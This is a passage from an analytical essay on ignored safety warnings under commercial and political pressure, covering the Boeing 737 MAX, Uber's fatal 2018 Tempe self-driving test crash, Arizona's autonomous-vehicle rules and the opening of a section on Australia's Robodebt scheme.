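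These emails show that Boeing employees described the failure more than two years before it killed anyone. Their colleagues considered the question and gave technical reasons for their answers, which were badly wrong but did not mention money or deadlines. The committee calls the engineers' concerns "prescient", but its staff searched for such messages after the crashes, and engineers on a large aircraft program presumably ask many similar questions that turn out to have reassuring answers.

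### Ed Pierson and the factory

Ed Pierson was a senior supervisor at the MAX factory in Renton, Washington. On June 9, 2018, he emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 program, about schedule pressure that he believed was damaging quality. "Frankly right now all my internal warning bells are going off," he wrote, adding that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane.

Pierson and Campbell met five weeks later. Pierson testified that he told Campbell the military would halt production over problems like these, and that Campbell replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing continued to increase production. The email is solid evidence of the warning, but the account of Campbell's reply relies on Pierson's memory.

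It is also unclear whether the problems Pierson described contributed to the crashes. The sensor that failed on the Lion Air plane was a refurbished part from another 737 that a mechanic had installed the day before the crash, not a part from Renton's production line. The Ethiopian plane had no known faults before its sensor failed, so a production defect is harder to rule out.

### Pressure on the people certifying the plane

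By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, so the independence of Boeing's authorized representatives was important. Boeing surveyed them that year, and of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the committee.

Boeing had no obvious reason to exaggerate these figures, and it collected them before either crash, so hindsight could not have affected the answers. But people who felt pressured may have been more likely to respond, or less likely because they were afraid. The survey also can't show whether anyone gave in to the pressure, or whether the pressure had anything to do with MCAS. The committee says the representative who asked about the single sensor did not take the concern to the FAA because no rule required it, which is a simpler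 explanation than pressure.

### The FAA after the first crash

Within days of the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions for dealing with a false sensor reading. Neither named MCAS, and the FAA later acknowledged that it had deleted a reference to the system from a draft.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing over 2,900 people. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Officials said they did not have the data to justify grounding it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee a year later that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate.

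If the fleet flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would average one every two years, and probably fewer at first, when Boeing had delivered only a small part of the fleet. This makes the decision look less reckless, because officials could reasonably have thought that a fix would probably arrive before another crash. But one crash every two years from a single known fault is still an extraordinary risk to accept for a modern airliner, and the second crash came three months after the estimate.

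FAA managers had also overruled their own specialists on other Boeing safety questions, including the MAX's rudder cable and the 787's lightning protection. Neither issue contributed to the MAX crashes, which suggests that managers overruled specialists even in cases that did not end in disaster.

### Boeing's replies and other investigations

Boeing told the committee that it had not hidden MCAS and that its employees had repeatedly described the system to regulators as new. It said it had told the FAA about the redesign and that FAA staff had observed the expanded system during test flights. Dennis Muilenburg, then chief executive, said Boeing had left MCAS out of the training material to avoid giving pilots more information than was useful. Boeing also said its experts and pilots had concluded that crews could manage repeated MCAS activation with familiar techniques.

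The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS but objects to how Boeing described the system. The 2013 minutes make Muilenburg's explanation look incomplete at best. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it would use both sensors and not activate repeatedly, and in January 2020 it recommended simulator training.

Other investigators gave more weight to the regulator's role. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, and that no study supported the FAA's guidance on how quickly pilots react. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would cope with MCAS together with the alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. These findings suggest that Boeing and the FAA shared a mistaken assumption about how pilots would respond, which could have survived even without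 commercial pressure.

Maintenance and crews were also factors. Indonesian investigators found that photographs offered as proof of the Lion Air sensor repair showed a different aircraft. The Ethiopian captain had reportedly not trained on his airline's MAX simulator, and his first officer had only 207 hours on 737s, but the captain himself had over 5,500. Both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Republicans on the committee called the report by its Democratic staff "partisan".

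### Applying the five questions

| Warning | Hazard named? | Reached someone able to act? | Not acted on? | Pressure the reason? | Hazard caused the crashes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow pilot response, 2012 | Yes | Unclear; Teal did not know | Yes | Not shown | Yes |
| Synthetic airspeed, 2013 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| Single sensor, 2015 | Yes, as a question | Unclear; Teal did not know | Yes | Not shown | Yes |
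| False readings and repeated activation, 2016 | Yes | Yes, a review meeting | Yes | Not shown; the recorded reasons were technical | Yes |
| Pierson, 2018 | Only in general terms | Yes | Yes, by his account | Probably | Not shown |
| FAA risk estimate, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Partly; the plane kept flying during work on a fix | Not shown | Yes, the second |

No warning gets a clear yes to all five questions. Commercial motives are well documented only for warnings with a weak link to the crashes. For warnings with a strong link, the recorded reasons are technical or missing. MCAS also does not fit normalization of deviance well, because it was new to airliners and Boeing had no history of failures in service to get used to.

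The evidence that commercial pressure influenced Boeing is strongest for what the company disclosed to others. Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training, which helps explain why it played down MCAS to regulators and left it out of the manual. The pressure may therefore have caused harm mainly by keeping information from people who could have raised the alarm, rather than by making managers reject warnings.

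### The criminal case

Prosecutors also focused on what Boeing told the FAA. In 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the government, but agreed not to prosecute if it paid a settlement and improved its compliance. In 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. According to Fortune (2025), the rejection worked in Boeing's favor because prosecutors then had to negotiate a new deal.

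The Justice Department instead signed a non-prosecution agreement on May 29, 2025. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists the terms as $444.5 million more for the victims' families, a $243.6 million fine, and $455 million for compliance, safety and quality programs. According to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026), prosecutors argued that a jury might have acquitted Boeing. O'Connor dismissed the charge that November, although he said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability".

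In March 2022 a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot, of deceiving the FAA about MCAS. He had asked the agency to let Boeing remove the system from the manual. The case against Boeing never reached trial, but a court ruled on the cause of the crashes in a dispute over the families' rights. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), the families' lawyer writes that they proved the dead were victims of Boeing's alleged crime, because if Boeing had been candid with the FAA, pilots would have received training that prevented both crashes. This is an advocate's account, and the ruling on victims' rights did not convict Boeing.

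On March 31, 2026, a federal appeals court rejected the families' challenge to the agreement and the dismissal (Fifth Circuit, 2026). Two weeks later, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal* (Chiem, 2026) reported that the families had asked the full court to review the decision. The dismissal stands unless that request succeeds.

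## Uber's self-driving tests in the Tempe crash investigation

The best-known warning about Uber's self-driving cars came five days before one of them killed someone, whereas Boeing's engineers had almost four years to settle their doubts about MCAS. The shorter interval at Uber makes it harder to tell whether anyone overrode the warning.

On the night of March 18, 2018, a modified Volvo SUV was driving itself around a test route in Tempe, Arizona. It belonged to the Advanced Technologies Group, Uber's self-driving car unit. The car hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over when needed, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

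### Why the car did not brake

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, obtained the car's sensor data and video. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

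| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then traveling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between standing still and traveling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then traveling along the next lane |
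| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency, but braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. The software also did not include crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. Uber knew that people did this, because it trained its safety drivers to look out for jaywalkers. Several drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

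When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second without alerting the safety driver. Uber explained that false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. After that second, the car braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even though braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

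The one-second delay probably mattered less than it seems. Based on the NTSB's speed readings, the car was about 22 meters from Herzberg when the delay began. Braking at Uber's limit of 7 m/s² over that distance would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 mph or more. Before the delay began, the software had already failed for over four seconds to predict where she was going.

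Volvo's own emergency braking was a more promising safeguard, but Uber had disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, a British research center, Thatcham Research, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided hitting the dummy or slowed down significantly.

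Uber had a technical reason for disabling Volvo's system. Both companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands from the two systems. Uber solved both problems within nine months of the crash by changing its radars' frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system should have priority.

### From two people to one

With both kinds of emergency braking restricted, the car depended on the person inside it. Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, and the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to the driver.

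Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had made recording simple enough for one person, and that the change let it put more test cars on the road. The NTSB agreed that the tablet made recording easier, but found that the driver still had more to do than before and that Uber had removed a safeguard.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought Uber had become complacent because its cars were performing as well as expected or better. This is hard to reconcile with the company documents described in *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018), which show that Uber was having trouble reaching a target of 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona. Waymo, its main rival, reported nearly 5,600 miles between interventions in California. The companies drove on different roads and may have counted interventions differently, but this is unlikely to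 explain such a large gap.

Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations filled the manager's role without any experience in safety management. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* adds that the unit had a technical System Safety team, so the gap in safety management was mainly in how Uber ran its tests.

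A camera filmed each safety driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. They still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber's policy was to fire anyone who used a phone while operating a test car, but the company fired only nine of the 18 and retrained the other nine.

Uber therefore knew that some of its safety drivers used their phones. It relied on colleagues to report each other, but after the fall of 2017 drivers usually worked alone. On her last trip, Vasquez looked down toward her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed her videos before the crash, and nobody had reported her.

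### Robbie Miller's email

On March 13, 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller sent an 890-word email about Uber's self-driving cars to seven executives and lawyers, including Eric Meyhofer, who ran the self-driving unit, and Jon Thomason, its vice president of software. Miller was an operations manager for Uber's self-driving trucks, according to the BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (2018) made the email public that December.

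Miller wrote that Uber's self-driving cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the technology or the safety drivers. He said a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February" and that the cars were hitting something every 15,000 miles. One had driven several meters along a sidewalk, and another avoided a crash only because a driver in the next lane swerved. Miller also complained that managers left incident reports unread for days or weeks, that some safety drivers lacked proper training, and that Uber rarely fired drivers for repeated violations. Uber kept half of the drivers it had caught using phones, which gives the last complaint some support.

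Miller recommended cutting the fleet by up to 85%, stopping tests after every accident, and reviewing even minor incidents immediately.

Miller left Uber three days after sending the email, as The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019) recounts. None of the recipients replied, according to a Daily Mail report cited in The Week's *Uber was warned of driverless car dangers before fatal crash*. By the time the email leaked, Miller was working for Anthony Levandowski, whom Uber had fired as head of the unit. This is a reason to treat Miller's later interviews with caution, but he wrote the email before the crash, so hindsight could not have influenced it.

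One of the lead safety drivers also emailed Meyhofer a couple of days before the crash, according to Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees in 2018. Most of the email was about long hours and poor communication, but the main grievance was the switch from two people to one. This was probably not Miller's email, because the writer had a different job and different concerns. Business Insider did not publish the email, so it is weaker evidence than Miller's.

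### Miller's figures and Uber's records

Uber's records seem to show a much safer program than the one Miller described. They list 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the crash that killed Herzberg. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's. In two more, a passerby vandalized a stopped Uber car. Uber's car hit something in only two. It hit a bent post in one and, while a safety driver was steering, a parked car in the other.

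This averages about two incidents a month, whereas damage nearly every other day would mean about 14 in February alone. But the 37 incidents include only those in autonomous mode, and Miller was probably also counting damage that happened while people were driving, since he blamed safety drivers as well as the technology. The fleet may also have been larger in February than in 2016. Miller complained that managers neglected incident reports, so Uber's list may be incomplete.

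Neither set of figures was a clear warning of Herzberg's death, because none of the 37 incidents involved an Uber car hitting a person. But Miller was right that the software and the people supervising it were both unreliable.

### The demonstration ride

In the months before the crash, the leaders of the self-driving unit were preparing to impress Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's new chief executive, with a glitch-free ride when he visited Arizona in April, according to a New York Times report quoted in Mother Jones' *Uber Really Shouldn't Be In the Driverless Car Business* (2018). According to the report, company documents called the trip "Milestone 1: Confidence". The leaders also aimed to offer a driverless service by the end of the year. Employees told Business Insider that the leaders feared Khosrowshahi would shut the unit down, in which case some of them would have lost jobs paying around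 $1 million a year.

In November 2017, a member of the product team sent engineers a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride at a big demonstration planned for the end of 2018. Two days later, several engineers said in an email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency.

The timing suggests that Uber sacrificed emergency braking for a smoother ride, and one employee pointed out that gentler responses might have that effect. But the engineers gave a different reason. They wrote that sudden maneuvers had "real-world risk" if the safety driver did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention, so they considered it safer to leave emergencies to the safety driver.

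Uber's crash records give this reason some support. In 25 of the 37 incidents, another vehicle rear-ended Uber's car. The records don't show how many of these collisions followed a needless stop, but engineers who saw such a list could reasonably have worried about cars braking without warning. A few weeks later, the engineers also restored some of the car's ability to swerve, which they would have had less reason to do if they only wanted a smooth ride. The same change could have served both purposes, and the email is not enough to show which mattered more.

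However, the engineers' reasoning was seriously flawed because it relied on an alert safety driver just weeks after Uber had removed the person sitting next to that driver. One engineer told Business Insider that teams in the unit often didn't know when another team had disabled a feature. This resembles the drift Rasmussen described. MCAS had one critical weakness, but at Uber the second person, hard braking, Volvo's system and the video checks were all missing or restricted on the same night.

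### Bonuses

Several employees said that Uber paid some staff bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, whether or not they had tested carefully. One former engineer blamed the bonuses for "everything that drives bad behaviors". Uber replied that only a few people had received them and that it had recently abolished them. It also conceded in its safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". Like its competitors, it had tracked how far the cars drove without human help, which could make safety drivers reluctant to take over.

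Uber therefore had the incentives that the economic theories describe, but there is no public evidence that anyone received a bonus for deciding to suppress braking or remove the second person. Safety drivers had a separate bonus scheme, which the NTSB says rewarded professionalism, collaboration and initiative. Vasquez earned that bonus for the last quarter of 2017.

### The dispute over the cause

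The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of safety drivers and its failure to guard against their inattention as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg crossing there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

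In *Death By Uber 3* on Visual Expert, the human-factors consultant Marc Green argues that this conclusion contradicts the NTSB's own analysis. The NTSB had found that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems for failures, and that they watch a system less closely the more reliable it is. Green thinks this loss of attention was perhaps the main factor in the crash, and that Uber made it worse by removing the second person despite warnings from some employees.

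Green is right that Uber should have expected safety drivers to lose concentration. But Vasquez chose to start streaming a show before the trip, although Uber prohibited phone use. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone in her position could be expected to respond instantly, but the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

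Vasquez's distraction and Uber's decisions were both necessary for the crash to happen as it did, so choosing one as the probable cause is partly a matter of convention. Uber's decisions matter more for learning from the crash. A second person in the car or working emergency brakes would have protected pedestrians from any inattentive driver, while firing Vasquez would have removed only one.

The criminal case concerned only Vasquez, whom prosecutors charged with negligent homicide in September 2020. On July 28, 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

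Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car again, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and set up a separate safety department. Meyhofer admitted to Business Insider that the self-driving unit had made "missteps". In 2020 Uber announced that it was selling the unit to the startup Aurora for $4 billion (BusinessLIVE, *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023). Uber now works with outside developers of self-driving vehicles, according to its safety guidelines (Uber, 2025).

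### Did Uber override the warnings?

Miller's email clearly meets two of the five tests. He named the hazard in general terms, as unreliable software and badly supervised safety drivers, though he did not predict that the software would fail to recognize a pedestrian. His warning also reached the head of the unit, who could have stopped the road testing that day.

It is less clear that Meyhofer and the others failed to act on Miller's email. They had only three working days between the email and the weekend of the crash, and reorganizing a large testing program could reasonably take longer. But they could have paused the tests while they considered the email. Tempe had 254 safety drivers and 40 cars, so Uber could probably also have put two people in each car quickly by running fewer cars at a time. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett,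 2018) relays reports that Uber discussed Miller's concerns in its safety review after the crash, but this doesn't show what the executives would have done without the crash.

No known reply to Miller mentions the demonstration, the competition or the cost, so pressure is only a plausible explanation for the silence. The link between his email and the harm is much stronger, because the 85% fleet cut he proposed would probably have kept the Tempe car off the road.

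The decision to remove the second person is better evidence of production pressure than the response to Miller. Uber said the change allowed it to run more test cars, and it had about five months to reconsider before the crash. The decision is also clearly linked to the harm, because a second person would probably have noticed that Vasquez was watching a show, or discouraged her from starting it. But the reports of employees objecting at the time are brief and don't identify a manager who rejected their concerns. Emails from the fall of 2017 could show whether Uber's managers knowingly accepted the risk or believed that the tablet had made the second person unnecessary.

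## Arizona's competition for self-driving tests in public records

Uber could remove the second person from its test cars without asking permission, because Arizona had no rule requiring even one person inside. Arizona's leaders advertised the lack of rules as a reason to test there.

### Why states could compete

In the US, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, and the states regulate their use on the road. According to the NTSB, this division left a gap for self-driving tests. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, had no standards for automated driving. It also did not require automatic emergency braking, so Uber's Volvos still met every federal standard after Uber disabled that feature. NHTSA invited developers to submit reports on their own safety practices but did not evaluate the reports. By late 2019 it had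 received 16, while California alone had issued testing permits to 62 developers.

Each state decided what a company had to do before testing self-driving cars on its roads. A company that disliked one state's rules could move its cars to another, and a governor who wanted the jobs had a reason to require less of companies than other states did.

### How Uber came to Arizona

Soon after Doug Ducey became governor of Arizona in January 2015, he ordered a state agency to stop citing Uber drivers for breaking taxi laws, according to CBS News' *Emails reveal Uber's cozy relationship with Arizona governor*. He then pushed through a law legalizing ride-hailing, which his predecessor had vetoed. In August 2015, according to Harris's *Uber Could Be First to Test Completely Driverless Cars in Public*, he signed an executive order on self-driving cars, which he unveiled at a joint press conference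 with Uber. The order allowed tests with nobody in the car, as long as someone could direct it remotely if necessary. Companies did not have to apply for permission or report anything.

California had regulated self-driving tests since 2014. In December 2016 Uber began offering self-driving rides in San Francisco without the required permit. Uber argued that its cars did not need one because they could not yet drive without a person monitoring them. On December 21 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars. Schneider (2016) reported in *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations* that the department said it could issue a permit within 72 hours of receiving a completed application.

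Uber had already warned that it might move to places with friendlier rules, according to KQED. The Associated Press (2016) reported that Ducey promoted Arizona as an alternative that day and the next, before Uber announced its move. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) listed "no special permits or licensing required" as part of the state's appeal. On December 23, Ducey welcomed the cars at the State Capitol.

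Uber's reason for leaving California to avoid a 72-hour permit is unclear. It may have wanted to avoid the state's reporting rules, which required permit holders to report crashes and, once a year, how often their cars' automated driving had disengaged. Uber's cars later needed human help far more often than Waymo's, which would have looked bad in such a report. But Uber did not give this as its reason, and it eventually resumed testing in California. After the Tempe crash, it suspended its California tests too, and then chose not to reapply for its permit there.

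On March 1, 2018, Ducey signed a second order, which required companies testing cars with nobody inside to state in writing that the cars met federal standards, could stop safely if the system failed, and had the proper registration and insurance. The statement was due within 60 days of the start of testing, and the transportation department had no process for checking it. Companies with a person in the car, including Uber, had to obey existing laws but did not have to file a statement, so Uber did not file one.

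Under the order, having a person in the car counted as a sufficient safeguard. The Tempe crash happened seventeen days after the order, with a safety driver behind the wheel.

### The governor's emails with Uber

After the crash, journalists reported on emails between Ducey's staff and Uber. 12 News, a Phoenix television station, obtained several dozen of them through a public records request. In August 2016 an Uber executive told Ducey's deputy chief of staff that the company would start testing "some self-driving functionality" that weekend, with safety drivers at the wheel. The executive also asked for "someone discreet" in the Phoenix police whom Uber could notify.

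The Guardian, which first reported the emails, took this as evidence that Ducey and Uber had collaborated on secret tests. Ducey's spokesman, Patrick Ptak, called the allegation "100 percent false". As proof, he sent Gizmodo a newspaper article from August 15, 2016, reporting that companies were already testing self-driving cars in Arizona.

Ptak was right that self-driving tests in general were no secret. Ducey had published his order a year earlier, and Waymo's cars had been on Arizona's roads since April 2016. Uber's request for a police contact also suggests that it did not mean to hide the tests from everyone. But residents could not have learned from any of this that Uber had started testing, and CBS News reports that Uber did not inform the public. In December Ducey welcomed the company as if it had just arrived, four months after his staff had learned of its tests. Uber was a little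 more open, saying that it would be "expanding" its pilot in Arizona, according to *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State* (Kokalitcheva, 2016).

The emails also record smaller favors. Ducey's staff set up meetings for Uber, directed its executives to Phoenix officials who could help lift an airport ban, and had the governor's office tweet Uber's suggested message about its food delivery service. Uber invited one of Ducey's senior aides to work from its San Francisco offices, but the aide did not take up the offer.

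The emails are good evidence that Ducey's office saw Uber as a business to attract and help, but none that 12 News and CBS News quoted warned of a safety hazard. The governor's office said it had given the emails to The Guardian the previous September, about six months before the crash. They became national news only after somebody had died, so similar emails in other states may have gone unnoticed (selection on the outcome).

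### What the oversight committee did

Ducey's first order also created a Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee. Despite its name, its job was to advise state agencies and universities on "how best to advance" testing, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Arizona Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee*. Ducey connected it to economic growth and said Arizona's policies had to adapt "to ensure we remain competitive in today's economy."

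The committee's chair came from the governor's office, and the other eight members came from the state's insurance, transportation and public safety departments and the University of Arizona. The committee first met on August 15, 2016, the same month Uber told Ducey's staff about its tests. By March 2018, when 12 News reported on the emails, it had not met again.

The NTSB concluded that the transportation department's "insufficient oversight" of testing contributed to the Tempe crash. But the weak oversight was mostly Governor Ducey's policy, since his order had never told the department to require applications.

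Arizona could still stop a company's tests whenever it wanted to. On March 26, 2018, eight days after the crash, Ducey suspended Uber's tests, which Uber had already halted.

### Three states in early 2018

Uber also tested in Pittsburgh, so Pennsylvania is a useful third case. The NTSB's account of the three states gives these requirements for early 2018, before California changed its rules that April:

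| Requirement | Arizona | California | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| State approval | None | Permit, after a review of the application | None |
| Person in the car | Not required | Required | Required by the general vehicle code |
| Special training for safety drivers | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Earlier tests in controlled conditions | Not required | Required | Not required |
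| Special crash reports | None | Required | None |
| Reports on disengagements | None | Annual | None |
| Cars with nobody inside | Allowed; written statement required from March 1 | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Pennsylvania had not yet issued any guidance on testing, and it required hardly more than Arizona did of a company with a safety driver in each car. Arizona was unusual in how heavily it advertised its lack of rules and in allowing empty cars, but the car in Tempe had a safety driver.

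California's rules might not have prevented the crash either. They allowed a single safety driver, and Uber had already trained its driver, Rafaela Vasquez, and forbidden her to use her phone. Regulators would have learned from the annual reports how often Uber's software needed human intervention, but the NTSB notes that critics think these reports can encourage companies to leave a system in control for longer when it is performing poorly.

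An application like the one the NTSB later recommended would have been more useful because it would have required Uber to explain how it planned to deal with inattentive safety drivers. A panel of experts would then have assessed the answer. An obvious follow-up question would have been who was watching the videos of the drivers.

Pennsylvania published guidance in July 2018, and officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. Companies testing above 25 mph needed either a second person in the front seat or extra training for a lone driver. The process was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and officials asked each for more information before approving it.

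### Did competition make testing less safe?

Ducey's public statements leave little doubt that competition for business influenced Arizona's rules. It is much harder to show that the rules made testing more dangerous. The NTSB found no comprehensive studies of whether state regulations worked, and it cautioned that California's and Pennsylvania's policies might not be the best ones. A single death is too little evidence to judge by, particularly because the companies drove different distances on different roads with different software.

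There is also little sign that states competed by weakening their rules. California still required permits after Uber's cars left. When it opened its roads to tests without a driver in April 2018, it required continuous remote monitoring and extensive earlier testing. Pennsylvania asked more of testing companies after the crash. In June 2019, 21 states had no rules on testing, but some may have had no tests to regulate.

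Ducey's defenders could point to Intel, Waymo, Ford and Cruise, which all established operations in Arizona in 2016, according to VentureBeat. Ptak spoke of thousands of jobs and opportunities. Light rules probably helped attract the companies, but Smart Cities Dive also mentions the state's mild weather and well-maintained roads. The other companies tested under the same rules as Uber, and none of their self-driving cars had killed a pedestrian before March 2018, so Uber's own failings explain more of the crash than Arizona's rules do.

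Self-driving cars may eventually save lives, which is another reason to welcome tests. Ibrahim, in *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*, cites Waymo's analysis of more than 271 million driverless miles, which found 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. These figures support allowing tests, but not necessarily Arizona's approach, since Waymo also tested under California's permits. By early 2019, it was the only company California allowed to test without a driver.

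### Weak oversight and ignored warnings

No public evidence shows that anyone told Arizona's officials about Uber's unreliable software or badly supervised safety drivers before the crash, so the state seems to have failed to look for these hazards rather than ignored a warning about them. Robbie Miller sent his email to Uber's executives and lawyers, not to the state, and Arizona did not require Uber to pass such concerns on.

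The closest thing to an early warning came from San Francisco in December 2016, when a video showed one of Uber's cars running a red light and cyclists complained that the cars seemed unable to make a legal right turn across a bike lane. KQED reported both problems before the cars reached Arizona. But California revoked the cars' registrations because Uber had not marked them as test vehicles, and neither problem caused the crash that killed Herzberg.

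In November 2019, after the crash, the NTSB warned Arizona that other companies could still test exactly as Uber had. It recommended that the state require applications and have experts review them. In 2021 the legislature instead put much of Ducey's 2018 order into law. The bill, summarized in the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2813*, passed the House 59–0 and the Senate 26–1. It lets a licensed person operate a self-driving car without a special application. A company that wants to run cars with nobody inside must certify that the cars meet certain standards and submit a plan for dealing with the police. The law also bars cities and counties from adding their own requirements, except at airports.

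The answer to the first three of the five questions is yes in this case. The NTSB identified the hazard and told the state about it, but the state did not adopt the review process the NTSB recommended. The near-unanimous votes don't show whether legislators were worried about losing companies to other states or simply thought the process unnecessary, and nobody has linked a later death to this decision.

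### State and federal rules in 2026

The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona* still tells companies mainly to follow existing federal and state law. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, August 2026) reports that other states are writing rules for driverless trucks amid public wariness and lawsuits. In November 2026, a bill to allow robotaxis in the District of Columbia failed in a council committee on a 3–3 vote, mainly because opponents feared job losses.

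Congress is considering two bills that would limit competition between states. One of them, the SELF DRIVE Act, would be the first federal law dedicated to self-driving vehicle safety. A House panel advanced it 12 to 11 in February. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that the bill would require manufacturers to prepare a "safety case", a documented argument that a system is safe, and would stop states from regulating vehicles with a safety case on file, except perhaps through rules on vehicles already in use.

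The other bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, covers commercial vehicles such as trucks. The House transportation committee approved it 62–2 in May (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). Manufacturers would have to show that a vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* describes the bill's limits on state rules as narrow. In the Senate, Ted Cruz has argued for a national standard, saying that inconsistent state laws slow companies down. But in October, Aued wrote that cities and states were still making up for the lack of federal rules and that the federal government needed to step in (2026, *Tuesday’s Headlines Do the Robot*).

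A national law would stop companies from choosing the state with the weakest rules, but it would not necessarily lead to closer checks. The SELF DRIVE Act would let manufacturers certify their own safety cases, much as Arizona lets companies certify their own driverless cars. The NTSB had wanted NHTSA to evaluate developers' safety reports. If the act passed without requiring such a review, California could lose much of its power to check cars before they reach its roads, and no federal agency would have to check them instead.

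## Welfare automation in public inquiries

When a government runs an automated system itself, the pressure comes from ministers and budgets, and the public servants best placed to object work for those ministers. Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented example. Government lawyers questioned its legal basis about eight months before it began, but it still ran for more than four years.

### How averaging created debts

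The person in the earlier example earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits in the other 13 fortnights, when they earned nothing. A hypothetical benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, can illustrate how averaging turned this into a debt.

The full A$500 benefit was correct for all 13 fortnights, but the averaged income of A$1,000 would have reduced it to A$50. The apparent overpayment was A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, and a 10% penalty could add another A$585, even though the person owed nothing. Averaging also understated the person's income during the months in work, but that didn't cancel the error because the person wasn't claiming benefits then.

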